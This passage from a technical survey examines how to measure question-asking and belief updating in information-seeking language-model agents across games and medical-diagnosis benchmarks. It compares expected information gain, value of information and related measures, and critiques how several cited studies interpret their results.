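|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 82.0% (61 cases) | 97.9% (243 cases) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 69.6% (23 cases) | 94.0% (184 cases) |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 63.6% (22 cases) | 94.4% (195 cases) |
| gpt-oss-20B | 39.1% (23 cases) | 74.8% (155 cases) |

In the cases counted, all four models had asked for what they needed, but their accuracy without the trees ranged from 39% to 82%. Most of the errors disappeared when the models had the trees, which suggests they often failed because they didn't know what the findings implied. The comparison isn't fully controlled, though, because each agent's questions determined which cases counted. Far more cases qualified with the trees, and these may have been easier or harder than the original ones.

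### Reading beliefs on another model's games

Trace transfer scores only the final answer. A tester can track how a model's belief changes by reading it after each turn of a dialogue that another model produced. Auzina and colleagues did this when they tested their readout on two small Qwen3 models, using games from DeepSeek-V3.2. Neither Qwen model chose the questions, so poor questioning on their part can't explain a flat or falling belief.

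The design works best for comparing two models on the same dialogues, and less well for comparing the games DeepSeek won with those it lost. DeepSeek probably asked better questions in the games it won, so the larger rise in belief in those games probably reflects its questions as well as how the Qwen models read the answers. Without a Bayesian reference, we also can't tell whether a rise was as large as it should have been.

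Auzina and colleagues also tried the reverse, improving the questions without changing the model that reads the answers. At each turn, the model wrote eight candidate questions. The researchers simulated the answer to each one and kept the question that most increased the model's belief in the true target. Success rates rose for Qwen3-8B, and for Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B after both had been fine-tuned on example games.

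This shows that the models could win more games with different questions, but it overstates how much better questioning would help. The selection uses the hidden target and the answers, which a real player doesn't have when choosing a question. It also gives the model eight chances per turn to name the target. If each candidate question had an independent 2% chance of being a correct guess, the chance that at least one of the eight was correct would be 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15%. A correct guess would usually raise the model's belief in the target the most, so the procedure would tend to select it and win the game. A fairer test would choose among the eight questions by expected information gain, before seeing the answers.

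### Replacing the answers with "Unknown"

Testers can also remove the answers to see how much the agent needs them. Zou and colleagues replaced every patient reply in MediQ with "Unknown" and changed nothing else. They did this before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only a correct final diagnosis.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with real answers | 41.25% | 61.00% |
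| Accuracy with "Unknown" | 30.50% | 55.50% |
| Fall in accuracy | 10.75 points | 5.50 points |
| Belief consistency | 78.7 | 92.8 |

Belief consistency is how closely the agent sticks to its initial judgment. Zou and colleagues conclude that training made the agent's final decision depend less on the patient's answers and made the agent more likely to stick to its initial judgment.

The experiment does show that the trained agent's score is weak evidence of its ability to gather and use information. It got 55.50% of cases right without learning anything from the patient, and random guessing among the four options would get 25%. (The paper's main results give 50.50%, not 61.00%, for MediQ after ordinary reinforcement learning, so these figures may come from a different run.)

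The smaller fall in accuracy could mean that the agent became worse at using answers, but it could also mean that the agent asked less informative questions, so removing the answers took away less useful information. The intervention removes the combined benefit of asking and updating, so it can't show which one changed.

The trained agent also had less room to improve because it did better without any answers. Huang and colleagues found that one model could answer roughly 60 to 70% of MediQ cases from the opening information. With the full patient record, that model got 86 to 91% right, so even ideal questions would have added only about 22 to 28 points. Running the same test on Zou and colleagues' trained agents would show how much of the available improvement each one achieved.

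A small change in accuracy can also hide many changed decisions. If the real answers corrected 20% of the diagnoses and made another 14.5% wrong, accuracy would rise by only 5.5 points even though more than a third of the diagnoses had changed. Comparing the two decisions for each patient would show these changes.

Chance may also explain part of the result. The accuracies are all multiples of 0.25%, which would fit a test of 400 cases. If the test had 400 cases and we treat the four results as independent, the 5.25-point difference between the two drops in accuracy has a standard error of almost 5 points. Pairing the results for each patient would probably reduce this error.

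The rise in belief consistency is also hard to interpret, because an agent whose first judgment is right more often should change its mind less often. An agent is also correct to keep its judgment when the patient answers "Unknown", unless the failure to answer is itself informative. An agent is stubborn only if it keeps its judgment when the answers give it good reason to change.

Zou and colleagues use a more precise version of the intervention to build training signals. They start with the agent's belief before one informative reply and have the agent update it twice, once on the real reply and once on "Unknown". The update passes if the belief moves at least as far after the real reply as after "Unknown". Both updates start from the same belief and question, so this isolates the effect of a single answer much better than replacing every reply.

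However, the test checks only how far the belief moves, so an agent that jumps to the wrong diagnosis passes. An agent that ignores both replies also passes, because its belief doesn't move after either one and the test accepts equal movement. Requiring a strictly larger movement would catch the agent that ignores both replies, and comparing the movement with a Bayesian reference would catch the one that jumps to the wrong diagnosis.

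### Two idealized indices

The theory by Zou and colleagues has separate indices for asking and updating. The asking index is the average rise in belief in the truth when beliefs are updated by Bayes' rule. The updating index is the average sum of all rises in that belief when the agent does its own updating.

The index for asking gives the agent beliefs updated by Bayes' rule, which it might never hold in a real game. Suppose an agent in the eight-animal game always asks the question that best halves the animals it considers possible, but forgets every reply. In a real game, it asks the same question three times. When the index is calculated, Bayes' rule updates the agent's beliefs after each reply, so its questions narrow eight animals to four, two and then one. Its belief in the correct animal rises from 1/8 to 1, which gives the highest possible score of 7/8.

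Replaying the agent's actual questions with a perfect updater gives a very different result. The updater learns only from the first of the three identical questions, so its belief in the truth rises from 1/8 to 1/4, a gain of 1/8. Both results are correct, but they differ because the index scores the agent's rule for choosing questions, while the replay scores the questions the agent asked.

We know the rule here because the example specifies it. For a language model, a tester would have to find out what the model asks when it holds the correct belief, but there is no direct way to give it that belief. Writing the belief into the prompt may change the model's behaviour in other ways, as Sobotka and colleagues found when they did this with decoded beliefs. The forgetful agent has also never had to choose a question with only two animals left, so it may behave quite differently at that point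 than it does at the start.

The index for updating has the opposite problem, since it still depends on the agent's questions. A perfect updater scores 0.875 if it asks three halving questions but only 0.375 if it asks about the penguin, the shark and the owl.

To measure updating separately from asking, a tester can divide the agent's progress by the progress a perfect updater makes from the same questions and answers. A perfect updater then scores 1 whatever the questions, unless the answers contain no information, in which case the ratio is undefined. The ratio can exceed 1 if the tester counts rises in belief but ignores falls, because an agent whose belief falls and rises again gets credit for the same progress more than once.

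The same problem affects the theoretical link between the two indices. The proof assumes that the total of an agent's future rises in belief in the truth can't exceed what a perfect updater would gain from the same starting belief, but this can be false. Suppose an agent asks only useless questions, and its belief in the truth falls from 0.6 to 0.4 and then returns to 0.6. The index for updating counts the return as a rise of 0.2, although a perfect updater would gain nothing.

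Zou and colleagues also assume that the average harm from bad updates is the same whichever question the agent asks. This seems unlikely for language models, since replies to vague or doubly negative questions are easier to misread. The theory explains how weak asking and weak updating could each limit improvement in the other during training, but its exact bounds apply only to agents that meet these assumptions.

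### Combining two questioners with two updaters

The most complete design varies both the questioner and the updater. Two questioners play the same set of games, and two updaters each read every dialogue and give a final answer. This produces four accuracies, one for each pairing of questioner and updater. The values here are invented to show how to read them.

| | Weak updater | Strong updater |
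|---|---|---|
| Weak questioner | 30% | 40% |
| Strong questioner | 35% | 75% |

With the weak updater, better questions raise accuracy by only 5 points. With the strong updater, they raise it by 35. The difference between these two effects is the interaction:

(75 − 40) − (35 − 30) = 30 points

A positive interaction means that better questions help more when the updating is also better. Zou and colleagues found a similar pattern in their replay, where question quality was more closely related to reward under stronger updaters. A tester who tried only the weak updater in this table would conclude that questions hardly matter.

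The interaction also means that the share of the improvement attributed to asking depends on which part the tester replaces first. Replacing both weak parts raises accuracy by 45 points. If the tester replaces the questioner first, 5 of those points are attributed to asking and 40 to updating. If the tester replaces the updater first, 10 are attributed to updating and 35 to asking. Reporting all four accuracies is therefore better than dividing the improvement into two shares.

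The size of an interaction, and sometimes its sign, depends on the scale used to measure accuracy. Suppose accuracy is 50% when both parts are weak, 80% when only one is strong and 95% when both are strong. The interaction is −15 percentage points, which could be mistaken for interference between the two improvements. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so once one improvement has raised it to 80%, the other can add at most 20 points. In log-odds, which have no upper limit, the interaction is slightly positive, at 0.17.

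This table uses finished dialogues, so it leaves out how updating affects later questions. To include this effect, the tester can run the games live and give the questioner the updater's current belief before every turn. Suppose the weak questioner and strong updater then reach 55% instead of 40%. If receiving the belief has no other effect on the questioner, the extra 15 points come from the better questions it could ask with a better belief.

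## Why can an informative question fail to help with the task?

An agent can ask questions with high expected information gain (EIG), update its beliefs perfectly, and still do badly at its task, because EIG measures how much the agent should learn regardless of what it needs the knowledge for. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, applied his measure to experiments whose object is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world", whereas an agent treating a patient has to decide what to do.

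### Information about the wrong thing

Suppose a patient has one of eight equally likely conditions, numbered 1 to 8. Conditions 1 to 4 need one treatment and conditions 5 to 8 need another. The questions "Is the number odd?" and "Is it 1 to 4?" both halve the list, so each has an expected information gain (EIG) of 1 bit, but only the second tells the agent which treatment to give. If the agent learns that the number is odd, the candidates are 1, 3, 5 and 7. Two of these need one treatment and two need the other, so the agent still has to guess.

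The value of information captures this difference. Sheridan (1995), in *Reflections on information and information value*, contrasts information in Claude Shannon's sense, which is a reduction in uncertainty, with the information value that Ronald Howard set out in 1966, which is how much more one can gain by acting with the knowledge than without it. For a single question, the definition is:

value of information = expected loss of the best decision now − average expected loss of the best decision after the answer

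If the loss is 1 for choosing the wrong treatment and 0 for choosing the right one, a question's value is how much it raises the chance of choosing correctly from the initial 50%.

| Question | EIG about the condition | Chance of the right treatment afterwards | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number odd? | 1 bit | 50% | 0 |
| Is it 1 to 4? | 1 bit | 100% | 0.5 |
| Is it 5? | 0.54 bits | 62.5% | 0.125 |

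Asking about condition 5 brings about half as much information as asking whether the number is odd, but it is worth more.

An agent that ignores the decision it has to make can ask far more questions than it needs to. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) describes a case where every condition except the last needs the same treatment, and the agent can only ask about one condition at a time. All these questions have the same EIG, so an agent guided by EIG may work through the list in order. With 1,000 conditions, that takes about 500 questions on average, although asking about the last condition would settle the treatment immediately.

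One remedy is to calculate EIG over the treatments instead of the conditions. "Is the number odd?" then gets 0 bits and "Is it 1 to 4?" gets 1 bit. This solves the problem in this example, but the score still doesn't reflect how serious each mistake would be.

### Rival measures of a good question

Psychologists faced the same problem when they studied how people choose questions. Nelson (2005), in *Finding useful questions*, compared several norms for a question's usefulness. Probability gain is the expected rise in the chance that the best guess is right. It equals the value of information when all mistakes are equally bad. Impact is the expected sum of the absolute changes in the probabilities. Bayesian diagnosticity averages how many times more likely the answer is under one hypothesis than under the other.

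These norms can conflict. For example, suppose a patient has a 30% chance of having a disease. A rule-out test is positive in all ill patients and 60% of healthy ones. A rule-in test is positive in 20% of ill patients and no healthy ones.

| Test | EIG | Impact | Probability gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | 0.18 bits | 0.34 | 0 |
| Rule-in | 0.11 bits | 0.17 | 0.06 |

A positive result on the rule-out test raises the probability of disease only to 42%, so "healthy" remains the best guess whatever the result. A positive result on the rule-in test proves that the patient is ill, which happens in 6% of cases and corrects a wrong guess each time. Diagnosticity can't distinguish the tests, because each has a possible conclusive result, which makes the average infinite.

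Now suppose that missing the disease is ten times as bad as treating a healthy patient. The agent should then treat anyone with more than a 1 in 11 chance of being ill, so without a test it treats everyone. The rule-out test spares 28% of patients an unnecessary treatment. The rule-in test has no value here, because even a negative result leaves a 26% chance of disease, so the agent still treats the patient. Which test is better therefore depends on how bad each error is, and none of these norms takes that into account.

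Nelson found that EIG, probability gain and impact can all strongly contradict diagnosticity, and that several earlier experiments could not show which norm people follow. Nelson, McKenzie and colleagues later concluded in *Experience matters* (2010) that people acquire information in a way that maximises probability gain. In *On the Measure of the Information in a Statistical Experiment* (2007), Ginebra saw no universal agreement among statisticians on what counts as a valid measure of an experiment's information, and proposed a minimal set of requirements.

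### Questions that only help together

A greedy strategy chooses the question with the highest score at each turn. It can fail even when the score measures the right thing, because some questions help only in combination. In the earlier example, the agent has to find out whether two switches are in the same position. Reading only one switch has an EIG of 0 bits about whether they match, and its value of information is also zero, though reading both gives the answer.

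Suppose the agent can also ask for a clue that is right 60% of the time. The clue has an EIG of 0.03 bits, while each switch alone has an EIG of zero, so a greedy agent asks for the clue. Afterwards each switch still has an EIG of zero. If the agent stops when no question has a positive EIG, it will be right 60% of the time. If it can get more independent clues of the same quality, it will need about 37 on average to become 95% sure, whereas reading both switches would have made it certain after two questions.

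Golovin and colleagues prove that the gap can grow much wider. Their example can be pictured as a laboratory that has to identify which of 1,024 equally likely conditions a patient has. Ten tests would be enough, but the machine that runs them may be wired backwards, which reverses every result. One extra check reveals the wiring, so eleven questions always suffice. However, neither the check nor any of the ten tests gives any information about the condition on its own. The agent can also ask directly whether the patient has a particular condition, which has an EIG of about 0.01 bits. A greedy agent therefore asks about one condition after another and needs about 512 questions on average. An agent that greedily maximises the value of information makes the same mistake.

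Calculating EIG over everything unknown, including the wiring, would give the check a full bit. But it would also give credit to questions about useless facts, such as the irrelevant third switch earlier.

Golovin and colleagues avoid this problem with a method called EC² (equivalence class edge cutting). It weights each pair of possibilities that call for different decisions by the product of their probabilities. A question's score is the total weight of the pairs its answer is expected to break up, and an answer breaks up a pair if it rules out at least one member. Among the eight conditions, 16 pairs need different treatments. "Is the number odd?" leaves four of them and "Is it 1 to 4?" leaves none. Reading one of the two switches breaks up three of the four relevant pairs, so that reading gets credit for preparing the next question.

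EC² is still greedy and can waste questions. With the switches and a single 60% clue, the clue removes 76% of the total weight and a switch removes 75%, so an agent using EC² asks for the clue first. It then reads both switches and finishes in three questions, whereas an agent guided by EIG may never read either switch.

### Costs and when to stop

The EIG of a question is never negative, so it gives an agent no reason to stop asking until it is certain. Suppose the agent is 95% sure which treatment is right, and the right treatment is worth 100 points and the wrong one 0. A test that would reveal the right treatment has an EIG of 0.29 bits and raises the expected payoff by 5 points. The agent should order the test if it costs 2 points but not if it costs 10. If the right treatment were worth 1,000 points, the EIG would be the same, but the test would raise the expected payoff by 50 points.

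Dividing each question's EIG by the points spent to ask it helps the agent decide what to ask first. A 0.54-bit question that takes 2 points ranks above a 1-bit question that takes 10. But the ratio doesn't show whether the higher-ranked question is worth its points. The agent also can't always wait for certainty. *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out that when tests are noisy, an agent can't bring its error probability down to zero even by running all of them.

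In Battleship, Grand and colleagues select the question with the highest EIG, then use a form of the value of information to decide whether to ask it. They estimate the chance that the best shot after hearing the answer will hit a ship and multiply it by a discount factor between 0 and 1. The Captain asks the question if the result is higher than the chance of a hit with the best shot available now. Suppose the best tile has a 40% chance of a hit now and the answer would raise this to 50% on average. With a discount factor of 0.9, the Captain asks, because the discounted chance is 45%. With a factor of 0.75, the discounted chance is only 37.5%, so the Captain fires without asking.

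An agent that looks only one question ahead can stop too early. Suppose it must say whether two switches match, where each reading deducts 1 point and a correct answer earns 100. Reading both switches raises the expected payoff by 50 points, before the 2-point deduction, but the first reading alone doesn't improve the agent's guess, so it guesses immediately. Looking further ahead solves this in principle, but Grand and colleagues note that planning over many turns is PSPACE-hard, which means nobody knows a fast method that works in general.

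### A wrong model of the answerer

Both EIG and the value of information depend on how the agent expects the answerer to behave. Suppose an agent is rightly 80% sure of a diagnosis and asks the patient's relative a question to confirm it. The agent assumes the relative is right 90% of the time, so it calculates that the question has an EIG of 0.36 bits and will raise the agent's chance of being right from 80% to 90%.

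In fact the relative is right only 60% of the time. If the reply contradicts the diagnosis, the agent lowers its belief in the diagnosis to 31% and changes its mind. Had it used the correct error rate, its belief would have fallen only to 73% and it would have kept the diagnosis. The agent always ends up siding with the relative, so it is right 60% of the time and would have done better not to ask.

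When Grand and colleagues had 15 models answer questions from human Battleship games, accuracy ranged from 52.5% for GPT-4o-mini to 92.8% for o3-mini. Suppose a question's correct answer is equally likely to be "yes" or "no", and the answerer is equally likely to get either one wrong. At GPT-4o-mini's accuracy, the question's expected information gain (EIG) is about 0.002 bits, compared with 0.53 bits at a 10% error rate.

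Repeating a question that the answerer misunderstands can make the agent more confident in a false belief. A patient who takes a blood-pressure pill but doesn't think of it as medication will say "no" every time the agent asks about medication. If the agent starts at 50% and treats the replies as independent and 90% reliable, one "no" lowers its belief that the patient takes medication to 10%, and a second lowers it to about 1%.

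### When expected information gain is a sound guide

Sometimes one question is at least as good as another for every task. David Blackwell showed that this is true when you could imitate the answers to the second question by adding random errors to the answers to the first. For example, asking someone who is right 95% of the time is always at least as good as asking the same question of someone who is right 80% of the time. EIG and the value of information never rank such a pair in opposite orders. Most pairs of questions aren't related in this way, so which one is better depends on the task. If the treatment depended on whether the condition's number was odd, "Is the number odd?" would be useful and "Is it 1 to 4?" would be worthless.

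EIG is also a good guide when the agent has to identify the hidden fact exactly, the answers are always correct and the starting probabilities are accurate. Golovin and colleagues explain that choosing the most informative question at each step then takes, on average, at most a logarithmic factor more questions than the best possible plan. When all candidates are equally likely, that factor grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Guaranteeing a substantially smaller factor is computationally intractable. The 20 Questions games come close to meeting these three conditions, except that the answerer can make mistakes.

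*Adaptive Submodularity* (Golovin and Krause, 2010) proves that a greedy strategy is competitive with the best plan for any adaptively submodular problem. Roughly, this means that a question's expected benefit never grows as the agent learns more. The guarantee doesn't cover the switches, because the second reading becomes informative only after the first.

Greedy EIG loses its guarantee when there is noise, but it can still do well. Golovin and colleagues simulated people choosing between lotteries with some randomness, and compared several strategies for identifying which of four economic theories best described each person's choices. In 1,000 simulations, greedily maximising EIG identified the right theory more often than asking random questions, and a fast approximation of EC² did better still. In 500 further simulations, where the details of each theory were also uncertain, EIG did marginally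 better than the approximation.

Greedily maximising the value of information did significantly worse than asking random questions in the first set of simulations, probably because one noisy answer rarely changes a decision. Suppose an agent is 70% sure of a hypothesis and the answerer is right 60% of the time. A contrary answer lowers the agent's belief to 61%, so its best guess stays the same and the question has no value by itself. Three contrary answers in a row would change the guess. Each question has an EIG of about 0.02 bits, which reflects this gradual progress. EIG can therefore be a better rule for choosing the next question, even though the value of information is a better definition of what a question is worth.

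### How much information success requires

Even when information doesn't guarantee success, an agent can't do well without enough of it. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *InfoPO*, a method for training agents that talk to users, derive a lower bound from a standard result called Fano's inequality. Suppose an agent has to identify one of M equally likely targets and is allowed to be wrong with probability δ. It starts with log₂ M bits of uncertainty. At the end, it may still be unsure whether its answer is right, which accounts for at most h(δ) bits, the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability δ. If the answer is wrong, it may also have no idea which of the other M − 1 targets is right. The information it gains about the target must therefore be at least

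log₂ M − h(δ) − δ log₂(M − 1)

To identify one of eight equally likely targets with 90% success, an agent needs at least 3 − 0.47 − 0.28, or about 2.25, bits of information. A yes-or-no question yields at most 1 bit, so two questions can't be enough. If the answerer is wrong 10% of the time, each question yields at most 0.53 bits, and the agent needs at least five.

The bound depends on what the agent has to identify. To choose correctly between two equally likely treatments 90% of the time, it needs only 0.53 bits, and a single well-chosen question to the same answerer provides exactly that much. But the bound doesn't account for how the agent uses the information. An agent can obtain all 3 bits about the eight targets and still name the wrong one.

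Kong and colleagues also claim that the same minimum applies to their training reward, which measures how much each reply changes the agent's next action, but this doesn't seem to follow. An agent could always ask the same three yes-or-no questions, which together identify one of eight animals, and then name the animal. The first two replies don't change what it does next, because the next question is fixed. Only the third reply affects the next action, and given the earlier replies it contributes 1 bit. The agent is right every time with a total of 1 bit by this measure, below the claimed minimum of 3.

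## Do better proxy scores go with better task results?

An agent can ask informative questions and still fail, but knowing this is possible doesn't establish how often it happens. Some studies only check whether agents with higher proxy scores also get better results. Others change the questions agents ask and check whether the results change too. The second kind gives stronger evidence, because an easy game or a capable model can produce both high scores and good results without one causing the other.

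### Games with higher gains are shorter

Hutson and colleagues compared the average gain per question with the number of questions needed to finish their game of guessing everyday objects. They used an accelerated failure time model, which estimates how much a factor stretches or shrinks the time until an event, here the correct guess. For the measure based on a language model's judgment (the "Bayesian" one), the coefficient was −0.57, so a game whose questions score one standard deviation higher is expected to be 43% shorter (e^(−0.57) ≈ 0.57). For the measure based on the ConceptNet database, the coefficient was −0.21, or 19% shorter.

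The rank correlation between average gain and game length was −0.63 for the Bayesian measure. For the ConceptNet measure, the paper gives −0.21 in one place and −0.25 in another. The two measures may not have been compared on the same games, since the published p-values fit a sample of about 110 games for the Bayesian measure and well over a thousand for the ConceptNet measure.

Part of this link is arithmetic, because the average gain is the total gain divided by the number of questions. If games end with similar totals, shorter games must have higher averages. In the city game by Pedrozo and colleagues, for example, every game that narrows the list to one city has the same total, so a model that gains more per question must finish sooner.

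The Bayesian measure also inflates the average score per question more in short games than in long ones. Because the belief starts out empty, the printed formula gives the first question close to 40 bits, whatever its content. If the first question scores 38 bits and every later one scores 5, a game of five questions averages 11.6 bits per question and a game of 25 averages 6.3, even though the questions after the first were equally good.

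These effects can't explain everything, because the correlation varied from −0.33 to −0.69 between models and prompts. But they make the 43% hard to interpret. A better test would check whether the gain from the first five questions predicts how many more the agent needs.

The same caution applies to the results for people. Two of the researchers and two volunteers played 40 games each, and their average gains correlated with game length at −0.95 for the researchers and −0.90 for the volunteers. Hutson and colleagues suggest that the measure may capture informativeness in general and not just a model's uncertainty, though they call this evidence preliminary. Some objects are also easier than others, and one with a distinctive use or material may produce both large gains and a short game, however well the player chooses questions.

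### Models with better questions tend to do better

In 20 Questions, Huang and colleagues found that models with a higher normalized expected information gain (EIG) generally named the target more often, but models with similar scores could differ a lot in accuracy. The table shows four of the models, with GPT-5-mini as the answerer.

| Model | Normalized EIG, mixed targets | Accuracy | Normalized EIG, objects | Accuracy |
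|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 0.156 | 17.1% | 0.164 | 11.0% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.156 | 22.5% | 0.156 | 13.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 0.167 | 27.9% | 0.161 | 26.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.177 | 47.7% | 0.205 | 33.0% |

Gemini 3 Flash has the best questions and the best accuracy in both sets. But on objects, Qwen3-30B's questions are slightly worse than gpt-oss-20B's, while its accuracy is more than twice as high. Qwen3-30B also ended with more uncertainty over the surrogate list of candidates, with a final entropy of 1.87 against 1.66 for gpt-oss-20B. This may be partly because a correct guess ends the game before further questions can narrow the list. Experiments that gave several models the same dialogue confirmed that models also differ in how well they use the answers.

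A question can also score poorly without doing much harm. Huang and colleagues measured the share of the belief on candidates for which a question had no clear yes-or-no answer. This share rose during most games, as the remaining candidates became harder to tell apart. Several of the stronger models asked many such questions and still did well, perhaps because the answer "pass" also gives an agent some information about the target.

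The logic problems allow a cleaner comparison because their outcome measure, final sufficiency, doesn't depend on how well the model reasons from the answers. Huang and colleagues correlated final sufficiency across models with three simple features of the questioning. The first was the share of questions in the first three turns that were about a fact in the minimal sufficient set. Its correlation with final sufficiency was 0.60 when one fact was missing and −0.05 when three were missing.

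Of the other two features, the share of correct questions from the fourth turn on had a correlation of 0.46 to 0.48 however many facts were missing, while the correlation for the number of turns rose from 0.19 with one missing fact to 0.66 with three. One correct early question is enough when only one fact is missing. With three missing, the first three questions are enough only if all of them are correct, so most models depend on what they do in later turns.

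Some models stopped too soon. With three facts missing, Gemini 3 Flash took 2.8 turns on average and obtained sufficient information in 40.5% of games, while GPT-5 took 4.7 turns and did so in 95.5%. But taking more turns wasn't enough by itself, since gpt-oss-20B at medium reasoning effort took 5.9 turns and succeeded in only 50.5%.

A wrong first question did little damage if the second was right. Huang and colleagues compared games in which the first question was correct with games in which the first was wrong and the second correct. For 12 of 14 models, final sufficiency differed by no more than 5 percentage points. However, the second group includes only games in which the agent recovered immediately, so the comparison measures the effect of one wasted question rather than a bad start in general. The game's design also keeps that effect small, because the agent had up to ten turns and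 no penalty for asking questions.

The models' written reasoning gave a better early signal. Before its first question, a model might consider asking about several facts. The larger the share of those facts that belonged to the minimal set, the more likely the model was to recover from a wrong first question and to end with sufficient information. This held after controlling for the model, the difficulty and the length of the reasoning. Merely noting that something was missing had almost no association with success.

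### Correlations can reverse between games and models

A proxy can correlate strongly with task results across models but weakly across games, or the reverse. The correlation across models uses each model's average, while the correlation across games uses individual attempts.

In the clinical tasks, Huang and colleagues found that conversations ended with the right recommendation more often when the agent asked for findings in the order of the clinical guideline. This held whether the agent had asked for all the necessary findings or only some. In their regression, the share of necessary findings the agent asked for was the strongest predictor of accuracy, and order was generally second. Order can matter because, for example, whether pelvic pain is acute or chronic changes which examination should come next.

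The averages for whole models look quite different. They cover cases with four missing findings and ten distractors, which are irrelevant questions the agent can also choose.

| Model | Findings covered | Order score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.743 | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | 78.9% | 0.775 | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81.4% | 0.702 | 62.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.5% | 0.814 | 54.6% |
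| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 53.6% | 0.838 | 33.9% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 53.2% | 0.819 | 31.7% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 59.5% | 0.767 | 29.5% |

Across these seven models, accuracy has a correlation of 0.95 with coverage but −0.60 with order, so choosing a model by its order score would tend to favor less accurate ones.

The likely reason is that the order score favours agents that ask for little. The printed formula counts a missing finding as an error, so the order score could never exceed coverage. Several published scores are far above coverage, which suggests that they were calculated using only the findings the agent asked for. An agent that asks for two of the four findings can put only those two in the wrong order. Among conversations with the same coverage, this problem disappears and good order goes with good results.

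In Battleship, the relationship between number of questions and score also reverses between people and models. Among the pairs of people Grand and colleagues tested, those who asked more questions scored higher (rank correlation 0.68). But GPT-5 asked about 8 questions per game and did well, while Llama-4-Scout and GPT-4o asked 14 or 15 and did badly. Another question probably helps a person who tends to fire too early, but Llama-4-Scout tended to use up all its questions at the start, and many of them provided no information.

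The level of evidence a tester needs depends on their goal. Choosing between two models requires evidence across models, while explaining why one model failed in some games requires evidence across that model's games. Choosing the next question requires evidence about single turns, which is the hardest to get because a game has many questions but only one result. The tester would have to change one question, let the game continue, and repeat this often enough to see a difference in the outcome.

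### Prompts that lead to better questions

The strongest evidence comes from restricting which questions a model can ask. Hutson and colleagues noticed that Llama-3.3 70B often asked a series of nearly identical questions, such as whether the object was made in Ohio, then New York, then Germany. The average gain fell sharply when the model asked the same type of question several times in a row. So they forbade two consecutive questions of the same type, and the model's success rate rose from 39.4% to 80.0%.

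Their second change was to require open-ended questions and allow yes-or-no questions only for guessing the object. By default, only 5.9% of the model's questions were open-ended, although these had a higher average gain.

| Model | Success by default | Success with open-ended questions | Questions per won game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3 70B | 39.4% | 97.4% | 23.3, then 8.3 |
| GPT-4o | 64.1% | 98.5% | 20.1, then 6.9 |
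| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 74.1% | 87.3% | 16.5, then 13.4 |

The proxy predicted the direction of the effect here but not its size. Open-ended questions scored only 0.24 standard deviations higher than yes-or-no questions on the Bayesian measure. If the coefficient of −0.57 applied to that difference, games would become about 13% shorter, but Llama's won games became 64% shorter. The answerer could now describe the object's material or use instead of replying "yes" or "no", so the agent received much more information per turn. The improvement therefore doesn't show that the agent had become better at deciding what to ask. The ranking of the models also changed, with Gemini going from first to last.

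A third experiment allowed only one type of question besides direct guesses. Llama won 35.8% of games when asking about attributes, 31.0% when asking about function and 18.4% when asking about location. The Bayesian measure ranks the three types in the same order, while the ConceptNet measure puts location above function. This favours the Bayesian measure, but a random ranking of three types would match the win rates one time in six. Repeating one type also makes its later questions less useful, and most objects have more attributes to ask about than places where people keep them.

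Some experimental evidence also links the number of turns to success. When Huang and colleagues allowed more turns in the logic and gene-regulation tasks, final sufficiency generally rose. With the same total number of questions, agents often did better when they could spread them over several turns than when they had to ask several at once, presumably because they could use each answer to choose the next question. In the easier school mathematics problems, though, a limit of one question per turn often made models stop too early and guess.

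### Choosing the question with the highest expected gain

In Battleship, Grand and colleagues selected questions by the proxy itself, which none of these changes does. The language model writes up to ten candidate questions, and a program picks the one with the highest EIG. A real player could use this method because it relies only on what the Captain knows, whereas the selection by Auzina and colleagues relied on the hidden target.

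EIG rose by up to 0.227 bits per question, and Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against people and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5 in simulated match-ups. But question selection was only one of three changes behind these wins. The program also chose each shot by its probability of a hit and decided when to ask and when to fire.

The separate tests show how much each part contributed. The score is the harmonic mean of the share of shots that hit a ship and the share of ship tiles hit, so it ranges from 0 to 1.

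| Change | Llama-4-Scout: EIG | Score | GPT-4o: EIG | Score | GPT-5: EIG | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.367 | 0.296 | 0.450 | 0.470 | 0.716 |
| Questions | 0.469 | 0.393 | 0.476 | 0.471 | 0.499 | 0.698 |
| Shots | 0.266 | 0.685 | 0.348 | 0.727 | 0.474 | 0.708 |
| Questions and shots | 0.479 | 0.741 | 0.501 | 0.753 | 0.499 | 0.722 |
| All three | 0.490 | 0.764 | 0.513 | 0.782 | not tested | not tested |

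For Llama, better questions nearly doubled the expected information gain (EIG) but raised the score by only 0.026. Better shots raised the score by 0.318 with almost no change in the questions. The results for GPT-4o were similar. GPT-5 already asked good questions and fired well, and neither change made a significant difference.

Grand and colleagues suggest that the weaker models couldn't turn the information into accurate shots. The table supports this for Llama, because better questions added 0.056 once the program chose the shots, about twice as much as before. For GPT-4o, the gain from better questions rose only from 0.021 to 0.026.

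Even with ideal use of the answers, better questions had a modest effect. One reason is that success in Battleship depends more on good shooting than on good questions. A simple program that asked nothing and always fired at the most likely tile scored 0.614, almost exactly the same as the human players, who asked about eight questions per game. It also did far better than Llama did with 15 questions. Because an agent can play this well without asking anything, any measure of its questions has limited ability to predict success.

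The same method had a larger effect in Guess Who?, where the agent must identify one of 100 characters. It asks eight yes-or-no questions about features such as hats and hair colour, then gets one guess. Grand and colleagues ran 60 games per condition.

| Change | Llama-4-Scout: EIG | Success | GPT-4o: EIG | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.413 | 30.0% | 0.454 | 61.7% |
| Questions | 0.478 | 45.0% | 0.512 | 72.9% |
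| Guess | 0.436 | 55.0% | 0.455 | 66.7% |
| Questions and guess | 0.478 | 72.4% | 0.506 | 90.0% |

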